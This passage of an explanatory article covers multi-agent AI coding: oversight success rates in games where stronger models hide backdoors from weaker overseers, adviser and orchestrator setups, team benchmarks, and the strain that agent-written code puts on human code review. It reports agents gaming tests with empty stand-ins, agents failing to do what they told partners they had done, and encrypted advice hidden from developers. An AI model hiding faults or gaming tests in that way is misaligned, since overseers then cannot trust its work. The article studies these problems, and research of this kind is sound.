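An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one match in eleven. Each rating applies to only one type of game, and a generally stronger model doesn't improve equally in all of them. In debate, stronger models became better judges but not more persuasive debaters. In Backdoor Code, they gained more as opponents than as overseers.

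From these trends, the researchers estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability. They allowed for a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one, all of which have to succeed in their oversight. Even with the best number of intermediate models, the estimated success rate was between 9.4 and 13.5 percent for three of the four games and 51.7 percent for debate, where a judge who guessed between the two debaters would be right half the time.

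The estimate for Backdoor Code is 10 percent, but the games were less one-sided, with even the strongest opponents beating the weakest overseers only about half the time. Stronger opponents won more often mainly because more of their faults worked as intended. Working faults from strong models were no harder to detect than those from weak models. The programs were also short, and many of the faults would have been obvious to a person.

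An ordinary reviewer has an easier job because most workers aren't trying to hide anything. But a worker that has to pass a test can still produce code that hides a problem, like the empty stand-ins that made Bun's packages compile. The reviewers on that project needed an explicit instruction to reject such workarounds, although they were probably as capable as the writers.

### Asking for advice during the work

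An adviser can prevent some faults that a reviewer would otherwise have to find. In October 2025, Cognition tried this with its own fast model, SWE-1.5, which did the work and could consult the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, called the "smart friend", whenever a problem seemed difficult. Yan says this closed a small part of the performance gap between the two models, with little loss of speed and little added expense.

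The main obstacle was that SWE-1.5 often didn't recognise when it needed help or what to ask. In this arrangement the weaker model has to judge how hard a problem is, and if it misunderstands the problem, it may also fail to see that it is hard. An orchestrator that delegates to cheaper workers avoids this because the stronger model assigns the work. Yan suggests requiring at least one consultation per task, always consulting the adviser on certain matters, such as merge conflicts, or training the weaker model to judge its limits better.

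Cognition gave the adviser a copy of the worker's whole context, because the adviser could miss something important when the worker sent only selected information. Broad questions such as "what should I do?" worked better than narrow ones, since a narrow question from the weaker model might be about the wrong thing.

If the worker hadn't opened the relevant file, the adviser tended to make up a theory about it. Cognition wanted the adviser to tell the worker to read the file and ask again. The adviser was more useful when it commented on problems the worker hadn't asked about.

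Yan concedes that SWE-1.5 wasn't good enough for the arrangement to work well. Its successor, SWE-1.6, did better but still not well enough. Cognition had more success when both models were strong. It has run Claude and GPT together in its product, and Yan reports real gains on the hardest problems, but again gives no figures. With two strong models, the worker mainly has to choose the one that is better at a particular job, such as debugging, writing tests or interpreting images, and has less need to recognise its own limits.

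Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) introduced a similar tool for developers in April 2026. A cheaper model does the work and can consult a more expensive one, which returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. The advisor has no tools and writes nothing for the user. Its advice is typically 400 to 700 tokens, so the cheaper model writes most of the text.

The worker requests advice without writing a question, and Anthropic's server sends the adviser the full conversation, including everything the worker has read and done. This avoids badly chosen questions, but the worker still has to determine when to request advice.

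Anthropic has published these results from its own tests:

| Worker and adviser | Test | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual (programming) | 2.7 points higher than Sonnet alone | 11.9% lower than Sonnet alone |
| Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.6 | BrowseComp (web research) | 41.2%, against 19.7% for Haiku alone | 85% lower than Sonnet alone |
| Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 | SWE-bench Pro (programming) | about 92% of Fable 5's score | 63% of Fable 5's cost |

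Surprisingly, Sonnet 4.6 cost less to run with an expensive adviser than alone. A good early plan can save the worker many steps, but some or all of the saving may come from Sonnet's shorter reasoning. According to a footnote, Sonnet used extended reasoning before its answers when it worked alone, but Anthropic turned this off and added a special prompt when it used the adviser. The adviser's contribution to the score could therefore be more than 2.7 points, if it had to make up for the missing reasoning, or less, if the prompt helped.

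The comparison for Haiku is better controlled because Anthropic turned extended reasoning off in every run. With the adviser, Haiku scored more than twice as high as it did alone, but still 29 percent below Sonnet alone. If that 29 percent is a relative difference, Sonnet scored about 58 percent, and each correct answer from Haiku and its adviser cost about a fifth as much as one from Sonnet. The pair cost more than Haiku alone, but Anthropic doesn't say how much more.

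The figures for Sonnet 5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, which also reports that Sonnet consulted Fable about once per task. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* similarly puts the pair's performance within 10 percent of Fable's. Each solved problem cost about 68 percent as much as with Fable alone (0.63 divided by 0.92). Neither source gives a score for Sonnet 5 alone, so the result doesn't show how much Fable's advice helped.

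Anthropic's models have the same difficulty as SWE-1.5. *Advisor tool*, a page in Anthropic's documentation, says that workers tend to ask for advice too rarely on programming tasks unless the prompt tells them when to ask. When Haiku 4.5 had not asked for advice in its first turn, a short reminder raised its success rate by about 7 percentage points. The same reminder made no measurable difference to Sonnet and slightly lowered Opus's success rate.

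A reminder can also come too early. In Anthropic's tests, most workers that received one consulted the adviser immediately, even if they hadn't yet read enough to get useful advice. On tasks where the worker would normally have waited until at least its seventh turn, a reminder before the second turn coincided with a drop of 3 to 4 points. Anthropic recommends that the worker consult the adviser after looking at the relevant files but before starting to write, and again on difficult tasks once the code and test results are available.

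Requiring the worker model to consult an adviser helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Haiku's success rate on a programming test rose by about 7.5 points when Anthropic required it to consult the adviser before changing anything. A similar rule lowered the score on a web research test by about 4 points. An adviser also helps less as the worker approaches the adviser's level, so a team that upgrades its worker should check whether the adviser is still worth paying for.

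The worker also has to decide how much to trust the advice. Anthropic suggests prompting it to take the advice seriously but to change course if a step fails or a file contradicts the advice. A passing test isn't enough reason to ignore the advice, because the test may not cover the issue the adviser raised. If the evidence and the advice conflict, the worker should consult the adviser again.

When the newest Opus model is the adviser, Anthropic encrypts the advice, so the worker model receives it in readable form but the developer doesn't. A developer trying to find out why an agent abandoned a design could see that it had requested advice, but not what the advice was. Developers who need to read the advice can use the older Opus 4.8, which returns it as plain text.

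Anthropic's adviser needs to see what the worker has already tried, whereas Cognition's reviewer does better without that context. When a worker consults its adviser just before finishing, the adviser in effect becomes a stronger reviewer that has read the worker's whole transcript. It may then have more information but also be more likely to accept the worker's interpretation of the task. Lin avoids having to choose by giving the transcript to some reviewers and not to others.

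### What a reviewer cannot see

Reviewers compare the work with a reference such as the specification, the rest of the code or common practice. If the specification is wrong, a reviewer that relies on it will approve the wrong program. In the bookmark export, code that includes private bookmarks meets the specification exactly but breaks the promise the owner emailed to her users. More reviewers won't help if none of them has seen the email.

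Cognition's reviewer can catch some bad instructions because it never sees them. It can do this when an instruction conflicts with a practice most programmers agree on, such as how to store passwords, but not when it breaks a promise that only the owner and her users know about. Even if the reviewer flags the private bookmarks in the export, Devin may leave them in because the specification calls for them. Lu and colleagues compared the theorem their agents had proved with the original papers, which existed independently of the agents' work, and found that the theorem was too narrow.

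Unfinished work is also hard to see, because a diff shows only what the writer changed. If the bookmark search should cover titles and web addresses but covers only titles, every line in the diff can still be correct. A reviewer that doesn't know the specification has no reason to object, so the limited context that helps it find bugs also makes it harder for it to notice omissions.

A second reviewer could check for omissions by trying each requirement in the specification in the running program. It wouldn't need the writer's transcript, so it could still start with a mostly empty context. But it can only check requirements that someone has written down.

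Reviewing changes one at a time can miss features that the product lacks. When Cursor's browser agents worked on rarely used features, a reviewer could have correctly approved each change while the browser still lacked features that people use every day. Someone would notice this only by looking at the whole product and knowing what it is for, and people can do that for only a limited amount of agent-written code.

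## Experiments on when many agents beat one

None of the companies described so far has published a test that gave a single agent and a team the same job and the same budget. Anthropic's 90.2 percent figure comes from comparing a team with a single agent that probably used about a quarter as many tokens, and Cursor's SQLite experiment compared one swarm with another. Several research groups have run more controlled comparisons.

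### The same budget for one agent and for several

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, researchers from Google and MIT compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work without contact, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the task, checks the workers' results and combines them.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate their answers over several rounds until they agree.
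- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but the workers can also write to each other.

The researchers tested nine models on six sets of tasks. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model was no longer available for two of the sets, which left 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. The researchers kept the prompts and tools the same and matched the budgets, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

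| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Relative change, best team | Relative change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2.1% | −14.9% |
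| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Overall, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3 percent. The small differences in the table mean little, particularly for software repair and command-line tasks, where each combination had only 20 tasks and a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

The financial questions divide easily into separate tasks. When several workers analyse a merger, one can read the regulatory news, another the company's official filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations. A single agent with the same budget searched these topics one after another and covered each in little depth.

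The Minecraft tasks are short sequences of steps. To make a wall from diorite, a type of stone, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe, move the diorite onto the crafting grid and craft the wall. In a centralised team, the orchestrator split this job among three workers and then had to coordinate them. One handled the recipe, another did the crafting, and a third checked the inventory, which all of them could already see.

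The tokens for that coordination came out of the same budget. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a centralised team 27.7, so the agent had about 670 tokens for each turn and the team about 170. A team with more tokens might therefore have recovered part of the loss in Minecraft. The budget was also very small by current standards, since Carlini's agents wrote about 70,000 tokens in an average session. The experiment shows how best to use a small, fixed number of tokens, but a company that can afford more tokens for a team faces a different choice.

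### How errors spread

Teams of independent agents performed worst on five of the six task sets, probably because nobody compared their answers. The researchers report that these teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams.

These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in each run's records. They don't count wrong answers. Over all the tasks, the single agent failed 53.4 percent of the time, centralised teams 53.7 percent, and independent agents 63.0 percent, about 1.18 times as often as the single agent.

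An orchestrator was most useful for catching omissions, such as an answer that ignored a company or a figure found earlier. These occurred in 15.8 to 25.2 percent of cases with a single agent, 24.1 percent with independent agents and 8.3 percent with a centralised team. Contradictions also became rarer. But adding messages between workers increased misunderstandings and conflicts over who did what, from 1.8 percent of cases in centralised teams to 12.4 percent in hybrid ones.

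The researchers also mixed strong and weak models on the web research tasks. In centralised teams, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one, for all three companies' models. Cursor concluded the opposite from its SQLite runs, where cheap workers followed an expensive planner. Web research workers probably face harder decisions than the SQLite workers did, because they have to judge what they find, and the orchestrator can't recover a fact that a worker overlooked.

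### How many agents

In the same study, teams of up to nine agents didn't improve steadily with size. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five in a centralised team and peaked earlier than Flash in a decentralised one. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. With *n* agents, the researchers' fitted curve is

$$\text{turns} = 2.72 \times (n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

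which predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. This curve comes from averages over very different kinds of team, so it is only a rough guide.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports tests in which agents built web applications in teams of various sizes. The number of tokens per agent was lowest in teams of about eight, but total token use kept rising as teams grew. If four agents used a million tokens each and eight used 800,000 each, for example, the larger team would use fewer tokens per agent but 60 percent more in total. A larger team is worth the extra money only if the application is better or finished sooner.

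### Two coding agents on one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents work together without an orchestrator. It contains 652 pairs of programming tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each pair, two agents each add one feature to the same library. The agents work on separate copies of the code and can't see each other's instructions or changes, but they can send messages at any time. At the end, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent adds both features.

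The researchers chose features that affect the same parts of the code so that agents had to coordinate. To make sure the features were compatible, the researchers also wrote a joint solution for each set. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines.

| Model | Both features work, one agent | Both features work, two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
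| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

The paper gives the loss as 30, 41 or around 50 percent in different places. Adding up the successes of all five models gives a loss of 46 percent. Each agent could take up to 100 actions and a higher limit didn't help, so the pairs weren't short of steps.

Some accounts cite CooperBench for a loss of 39 to 70 percent. Khatua and colleagues mention that range only when discussing earlier work, and they attribute it to another paper. The figures match the Minecraft results in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, so they measure one kind of sequential planning, not programming or teams in general.

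Messages between the agents made almost no difference to success. Pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded 27.9 percent of the time with or without them. Some models spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication. Messages did reduce merge conflicts, especially when an agent sent its plan in the first turn. Conflicts occurred in 29.4 percent of the runs that began this way and in 51.5 percent of the others.

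One pair had to extend a grouping function in Jinja, a library for generating web pages. The first agent added an option for whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same group, and the second added an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages with more than 3,000 words, nearly all about which lines each would edit. The first option was supposed to be off by default, but the second agent reported it as on, and the first never corrected the mistake. As in Yan's Flappy Bird example, the agents had agreed where to work but not what the result should do.

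Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42 percent, an agent announced its plans but its partner didn't take them into account. In 32 percent, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26 percent, the agents failed to communicate, for example because one never answered a question. The agents couldn't see each other's code, so they couldn't check claims such as "I added the handler at line 50".

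This research builds on the classification in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025), which sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: poor specification, misalignment between agents and weak verification. The paper studied systems built on models such as GPT-4o, so the failure frequencies it reports are now mainly of historical interest, but the groups still fit more recent cases. Lin's incomplete instructions for the browser are a specification failure, the Jinja default is a misalignment, and accepting the compiler because it passed its tests is a verification failure.

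In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Some decline would be expected if each additional agent added another feature that had to work. If the features succeeded independently, a 68.6 percent success rate for two would mean about 83 percent for each one, which would give 57 percent for three and 47 percent for four. The observed rates are lower, so the agents probably also interfered with each other.

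CooperBench is harsher than most real systems. Agents can't try out the merged program before they finish, and no orchestrator or neutral agent settles their disagreements. Cursor's swarm and Carlini's compiler team let agents merge and repair the code repeatedly. The results therefore support Yan's doubts about agents that negotiate as equals, but they don't show how well an orchestrator with a good verifier would do on the same features.

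### Splitting the work and combining the results

In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as orchestrators, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 400 tasks included downloading the correct versions of files from among near-identical copies, finding the cause of a software failure and writing a survey of several papers. The orchestrator couldn't use tools or solve a task itself. It had to create workers, choose a model for each from a fixed list and combine what they returned.

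The researchers measured orchestration in two ways. They scored the final results, and they had a language model judge how the orchestrator had worked. The judge gave separate scores for three things:

- Splitting: whether the subtasks made sense.
- Assigning: whether the orchestrator chose suitable workers and gave them clear responsibilities.
- Combining: whether it turned their results into a coherent answer.

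Combining scored lowest on average across the tasks and models, and weaker models had particular trouble with it. The drop was largest in survey writing and in broad web searches whose results had to fit into one table. In mathematics, however, splitting the problem was the hardest part.

A lower score for combining doesn't prove that models are worse at combining than at splitting. The judge applied a different standard to each skill, so a 70 for combining and an 80 for splitting may not be comparable. An orchestrator also combines the results last, so earlier mistakes can lower its combining score. If it assigns two workers the same papers and forgets another group of papers, even a good writer would struggle to produce a complete survey. A stricter experiment would give every model the same workers' reports and ask it only to combine them. Gao and colleagues compared the judge's scores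 with human ratings, but acknowledge that the judge may still be biased.

GPT-5.4 was the best orchestrator, averaging 50.5, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.5. The best single agent, the much weaker GPT-5 mini, scored 24.4. The researchers didn't test GPT-5.4 alone, so the gap may partly reflect the stronger model rather than the team. Claude Haiku 4.5 allows a fairer comparison because it appears in both roles. It scored 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 alone, although it did worse as an orchestrator on the file downloads. The budgets weren't equal, so some of the orchestrator's advantage may come from using more tokens.

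AOrchestra also creates its workers as needed but runs them one at a time, so comparing it with the parallel system gives some idea of what parallel work adds. With GPT-5.4 as the orchestrator in both, the parallel system scored clearly higher at answering questions about many long documents (48.8 against 36.0) and somewhat higher at writing surveys (48.2 against 43.6). The two were practically equal at web searches and at finding the causes of failures. They differ in other ways too, so running workers in parallel may not explain the whole difference.

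Gao and colleagues also tested whether orchestrators can learn from earlier attempts. They added notes from those attempts to the orchestrator's context, consisting of practical tips, advice on how to organise each kind of task, and descriptions of what each worker model was good at. GPT-5.4's score rose from 10.0 to 16.4 for finding the causes of failures and from 48.2 to 54.7 for survey writing. The descriptions of the worker models helped most. These results are better evidence for shared notes than Cursor gave for its Field Guide, but the notes came from attempts at the same benchmark and might help less with unfamiliar work.

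### Training a model to delegate

Kimi K2.5, one of the models in SwarmBench, learned during training to run many workers at once. Its maker, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, says in the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) that it used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward.

If the reward depends only on the final result, a model tends to fall back on working alone. At first it is bad at dividing tasks, so its attempts with workers often score lower than its attempts without them. Training then reinforces working alone, and the model never practises delegation enough to get better at it. Moonshot calls this "serial collapse" and uses a reward with three terms to prevent it:

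$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term rewards the orchestrator for starting workers. By itself, this would encourage it to start dozens of workers with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards it for subtasks the workers complete. The third term measures the quality of the final result. During training, Moonshot gradually reduces the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end the reward depends only on the quality of the result.

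Only the orchestrator learns, while the workers stay fixed. If both changed at once, it would be hard to tell which one caused a success or failure, because a team can reach the right answer even when one worker makes a mistake, or fail even when most workers do well.

Moonshot also limits how long a job may take, using a measure called critical steps. It divides a job into stages, and for each stage *t* it adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest worker:

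$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_t \left( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \right)$$

Suppose an orchestrator takes one step to start three workers, which need 12, 8 and 5 steps. It then takes one step to start two more, which need 6 and 4, and finally writes the answer in two steps.

| Stage | Orchestrator | Workers | Critical steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12, 8, 5 | 13 | 26 |
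| 2 | 1 | 6, 4 | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | 2 | none | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | | 22 | 39 |

If the orchestrator divides the first stage more evenly, so that the workers need 9, 8 and 8 steps, the total falls to 19 critical steps, although the team does the same amount of work. The measure therefore improves with balanced division, but it doesn't reflect the team's total work. The orchestrator could add ten more workers with nine steps each to that stage, and the team would take 90 more steps while the number of critical steps stayed at 19.

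In SwarmBench, Kimi K2.5 ran more workers at once than any other orchestrator, which suggests it learned to delegate. But Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with only a moderate number of workers. Kimi's average score of 32.8 was the second lowest of the ten orchestrators, so learning to start many workers didn't make it good at everything else an orchestrator has to do. Kimi may also have been held back by a harness different from the one Moonshot trained it in.

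### Delegating too much or too little

An orchestrator also has to recognise when a job doesn't need workers. To test this, *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models from 2026 166 office tasks, such as preparing a presentation on recent research. Each model worked in the same harness both alone and with the option to delegate. The researchers had decided beforehand that 89 of the tasks would benefit from workers and that a single agent could handle the other 77 efficiently.

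The descriptions of the available workers also affected how often a model delegated. DeepSeek V4 Flash used workers on 49 tasks when the harness offered general types, such as an explorer and a coder, and on 118 tasks when it offered specialists, such as a financial analyst and a report writer.

The next table shows five of the models with specialist workers. The last three columns compare each model's results with workers to its results alone, on the tasks where it chose to delegate. I calculated these ratios from the benchmark's scores, which give the team's result as a percentage of the team and solo results added together. For example, Kimi K3's success score of 56.4 percent means it solved 56.4 / 43.6, or 1.29, times as many tasks with workers as alone. The comparisons of steps and cost include only solved tasks.

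| Model | Didn't delegate when useful | Delegated unnecessarily | Tasks solved | Critical steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | +29% | −1% | −4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | +19% | 0% | +60% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | +3% | −10% | +47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | −15% | +14% | +93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | −26% | +27% | +165% |

GPT-5.6 Sol delegated almost everything and solved fewer tasks at more than two and a half times the cost. Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot, missed half of the useful opportunities to delegate but was the only one of the eight that improved on all three measures. Delegating less did not ensure a good result, since MiniMax-M3 delegated even less than Kimi K3 and still did worse with workers than without.

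Ding and colleagues recommend delegation for most of the open models they tested, but recommend that the two closed ones, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, work alone. Two closed models are a small sample to generalise from. The harness was also a modified version of Moonshot's Kimi Code, which may have suited Moonshot's Kimi K3 better than models from companies with their own harnesses.

To test whether better decisions about delegation would solve the problem, the researchers gave DeepSeek V4 Flash their own ideal plan for each task. It followed the plans closely but solved about as many tasks as it did alone, so deciding when to delegate wasn't the main obstacle for this model. It needed 13 percent fewer critical steps but cost more than three times as much. The plans were designed to allow as much parallel work as possible and to keep long searches out of the orchestrator's context, so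 plans designed to save money might have done better.

The researchers also sorted all 1,328 comparisons (166 tasks for each of eight models) by whether the option to delegate had helped, either by solving a task or by saving steps or money. It helped in 625 cases and hurt in 703. But in 305 of the helpful cases, the agent didn't use any workers. Ding and colleagues suggest that instructions about delegation sometimes lead an agent to a better solution of its own. Chance is a simpler explanation. An agent rarely does a task the same way twice, and it also worked alone in 254 of the harmful cases. Excluding all the cases in which the agent worked alone, delegation helped in 320 and hurt in 449.

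When delegation did help, it was usually because workers kept long material out of the orchestrator's context or because the job was too long for one agent. The harm often came from unnecessary workers or from an orchestrator that passed on a worker's mistake without checking it.

### Which tasks gain from a team

The most useful predictor of whether a team of agents will beat a single agent is whether the parts of a task can proceed without waiting for each other. This predicts the result much better than the task's general difficulty does. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* rates each set of tasks for complexity on a scale from 0 to 1. Financial analysis scores 0.407 and Minecraft planning 0.419, but teams did far better than a single agent on the first and far worse on the second.

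As Yan's argument implies, the decisions made in each part also have to be independent of those made in the others. In CooperBench they aren't, because both features depend on choices about the same code. Reading tasks have fewer such dependencies, which fits the gains in financial research and the savings that MS-Eval found when workers took over long searches.

How well a single agent already does may matter too. The researchers in the equal-budget study estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45 percent of the tasks. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

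$$0.040 - 0.236\,z$$

where *z* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at *z* = 0.17, which corresponds to about 45 percent. But the 0.040 is so uncertain that it could plausibly be anything from −0.074 to 0.155, and this alone would move the threshold from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

The result is also weaker in a stricter analysis that accounts for the data coming from only six sets of tasks. The office tasks contradict the threshold, since a decentralised team improved on a single agent that already solved 62.9 percent of them. So 45 percent isn't a reliable cut-off, though it is reasonable to expect less from a team when one agent does well, because less is left to improve.

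The same study found that teams are less suited to tasks with many tools, perhaps because each agent has too few tokens left to use the tools properly. This result is also uncertain, and the office tasks, which had the most tools of the six sets, are again an exception. The statistical model used the type of task and measurements of how each team worked, and it picked the best arrangement for 87 percent of the combinations held back for testing. However, those combinations came from the same six sets of tasks, and the model was much less reliable at predicting actual scores on a new kind of task. A company with a different kind of work would learn more by trying both arrangements on a sample of its own tasks, with the same budget for each.

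### Long projects and unclear goals

All of these tests are short. MS-Eval stops an agent after 100 steps or two hours, and the features in CooperBench would take a programmer at most a few hours each. Carlini's sixteen agents needed two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions to write their compiler. At the same pace, one agent would have needed up to 32 weeks for that many sessions, so even a team that wasted half of its work could still have finished months before a single agent. But incompatible decisions also have more time to accumulate in a long project, and later work makes them harder to undo. Short tests don't measure either effect, so they can't settle whether large teams are worthwhile for large programs.

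The goals in these tests are also fixed from the start. Khatua and colleagues made sure that every set of features was compatible, but real requests may conflict, and then someone has to decide which to give up. MS-Eval has no user to consult, and a reply without a tool call ends the run. An agent that stopped to ask the owner of the bookmarking application whether the export should include private bookmarks would probably fail the task.

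## How much agent-written code people can review

At work, unlike in these tests, an agent can ask someone what to do. But the people who answer its questions also have to check its output, and agents write code much faster than people can read it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a company through this change for more than two years.

### A company that had to double its output

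The company sells software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to double their productivity within a year by using AI. He chose merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure and did not limit spending on AI tools. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

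The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of the increase, since other things at the company changed too. Developers adopted the tools in different months, so to isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, using other developers' output in the same months to adjust for changes that affected everyone. For example, if all the developers had reacted to the target by splitting their work into 10 percent more pull requests, that increase would cancel out.

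Their preferred model is

$$\log(y_{it}) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta_1 A_{it} + \beta_2 \log(1 + C_{i,t-1}) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where *y* is the number of pull requests that developer *i* opened in month *t*, *α* is that developer's usual level, and *δ* covers whatever affected everyone that month. *A* is 1 if the developer used an AI tool that month and 0 otherwise, *C* is the number of AI-written lines the developer had accumulated by the month before, and *ε* is the unexplained rest. An increase of *b* on the logarithmic scale multiplies output by *e* to the power *b*. Adopting AI added 0.11, or about 12 percent. Together with accumulated use, the gain reached 0.38 by April 2026, or 46 percent more pull requests.

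The part of the effect that comes from accumulated use is less certain, because productive developers also accumulate AI-written code faster. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, estimate the average effect of adoption at 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly distinguishable from zero.

The researchers found little sign that the public target led people to inflate the number it measured. Splitting pull requests would have made the median one smaller, but it grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Longer changes may just contain wordier code, though, and the researchers had no records of what the company released.

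He and his colleagues consider the result an upper bound for other companies, because this one was unusually keen on AI, had unlimited tool budgets and worked on a lot of new code. Adoption raised output by 44 percent in newer code repositories but by only 12 percent in those created before 2022, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 for each pull request.

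### What happened to code review

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by automating reviews.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
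| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests tripled, and the share that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent, so the number without human review grew roughly ninefold. People still reviewed some pull requests carefully. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled per reviewer. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the records can't show whether they did.

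Pull requests the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than others of the same size by the same author in the same month. Among merged pull requests that received a written comment, the slowest tenth originally took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. This threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more changes were merged without a written comment.

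He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 percent. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, about five times as many went unmerged. The merge rate is also a poor measure of quality when the reviewers have changed.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. That is somewhat better evidence, but it misses faults that nobody traced to a particular change, and code that works but is hard to maintain. Developers opened more bug fixes in the week after merging an AI-labelled change, but new features increased by almost the same amount. These results make a sudden drop in quality unlikely but can't rule out a slow one, particularly since AI reviewers missed most of what people flagged in Kumar's tests.

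### From more code to more releases

A company can merge many more changes without a proportional increase in the software it releases. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier, to avoid a comparison group that included undetected AI users. Developers who used autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents made 180 percent more commits, but worked on only 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases.

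Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still need people. In their model, if the amount of code grows by a factor *A* and people put the same effort into the next stage, the output of that stage grows by a factor of

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here *θ* is the percentage by which that output rises when the amount of code rises by 1 percent, and *σ* measures how easily extra code can replace human effort. The results fit a *σ* of 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. If *θ* is 0.5, doubling the amount of code would raise output by 21 percent, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26 percent. This ceiling resembles the one in Amdahl's law, with human effort as the limiting part.

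Code review is one of these human stages, but it probably explains only part of the gap. The estimates for interactive agents such as Claude Code show where the gains shrink:

| Measure | Increase with interactive agents |
|---|---|
| Lines changed | 741% |
| Commits | 109% |
| Pull requests opened | 65% |
| Releases | 20% |

Lines per pull request rose about fivefold, while pull requests per release rose by only about 38 percent. Most of the gain in lines therefore disappeared before anyone else had a pull request to review. Some of that gain was just wordier code, which agents tend to write. Commits are a fairer starting point, but commits per pull request also rose, by about 26 percent.

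The 38 percent also includes more than review. Someone has to test a release and decide when to publish it, and a release can contain more changes than before. But developers often read and correct an agent's code before they open a pull request. If that counts as review, review explains more of the gap.

Faster review wouldn't guarantee that anyone uses the software, either. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in major app marketplaces, but no increase in use of new applications during their first three months.

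According to MIT Sloan, Demirer advises looking for work that takes up too much of people's time and seeing whether AI can help. The company he and his colleagues studied used AI this way for code review, and in the end about a third of its code changes had no human review.

### How long it takes to read a million lines

The port of Bun added about a million lines in 11 days. The table shows how long one person would need to read them at six hours a day. It uses 400 lines an hour for careful reading, with a slower and a faster rate for comparison. These rates are assumed, not measured, and real ones vary with the reader and the code.

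| Lines per hour | Total hours | Working days for one person | People needed to finish in 11 days |
|---|---|---|---|
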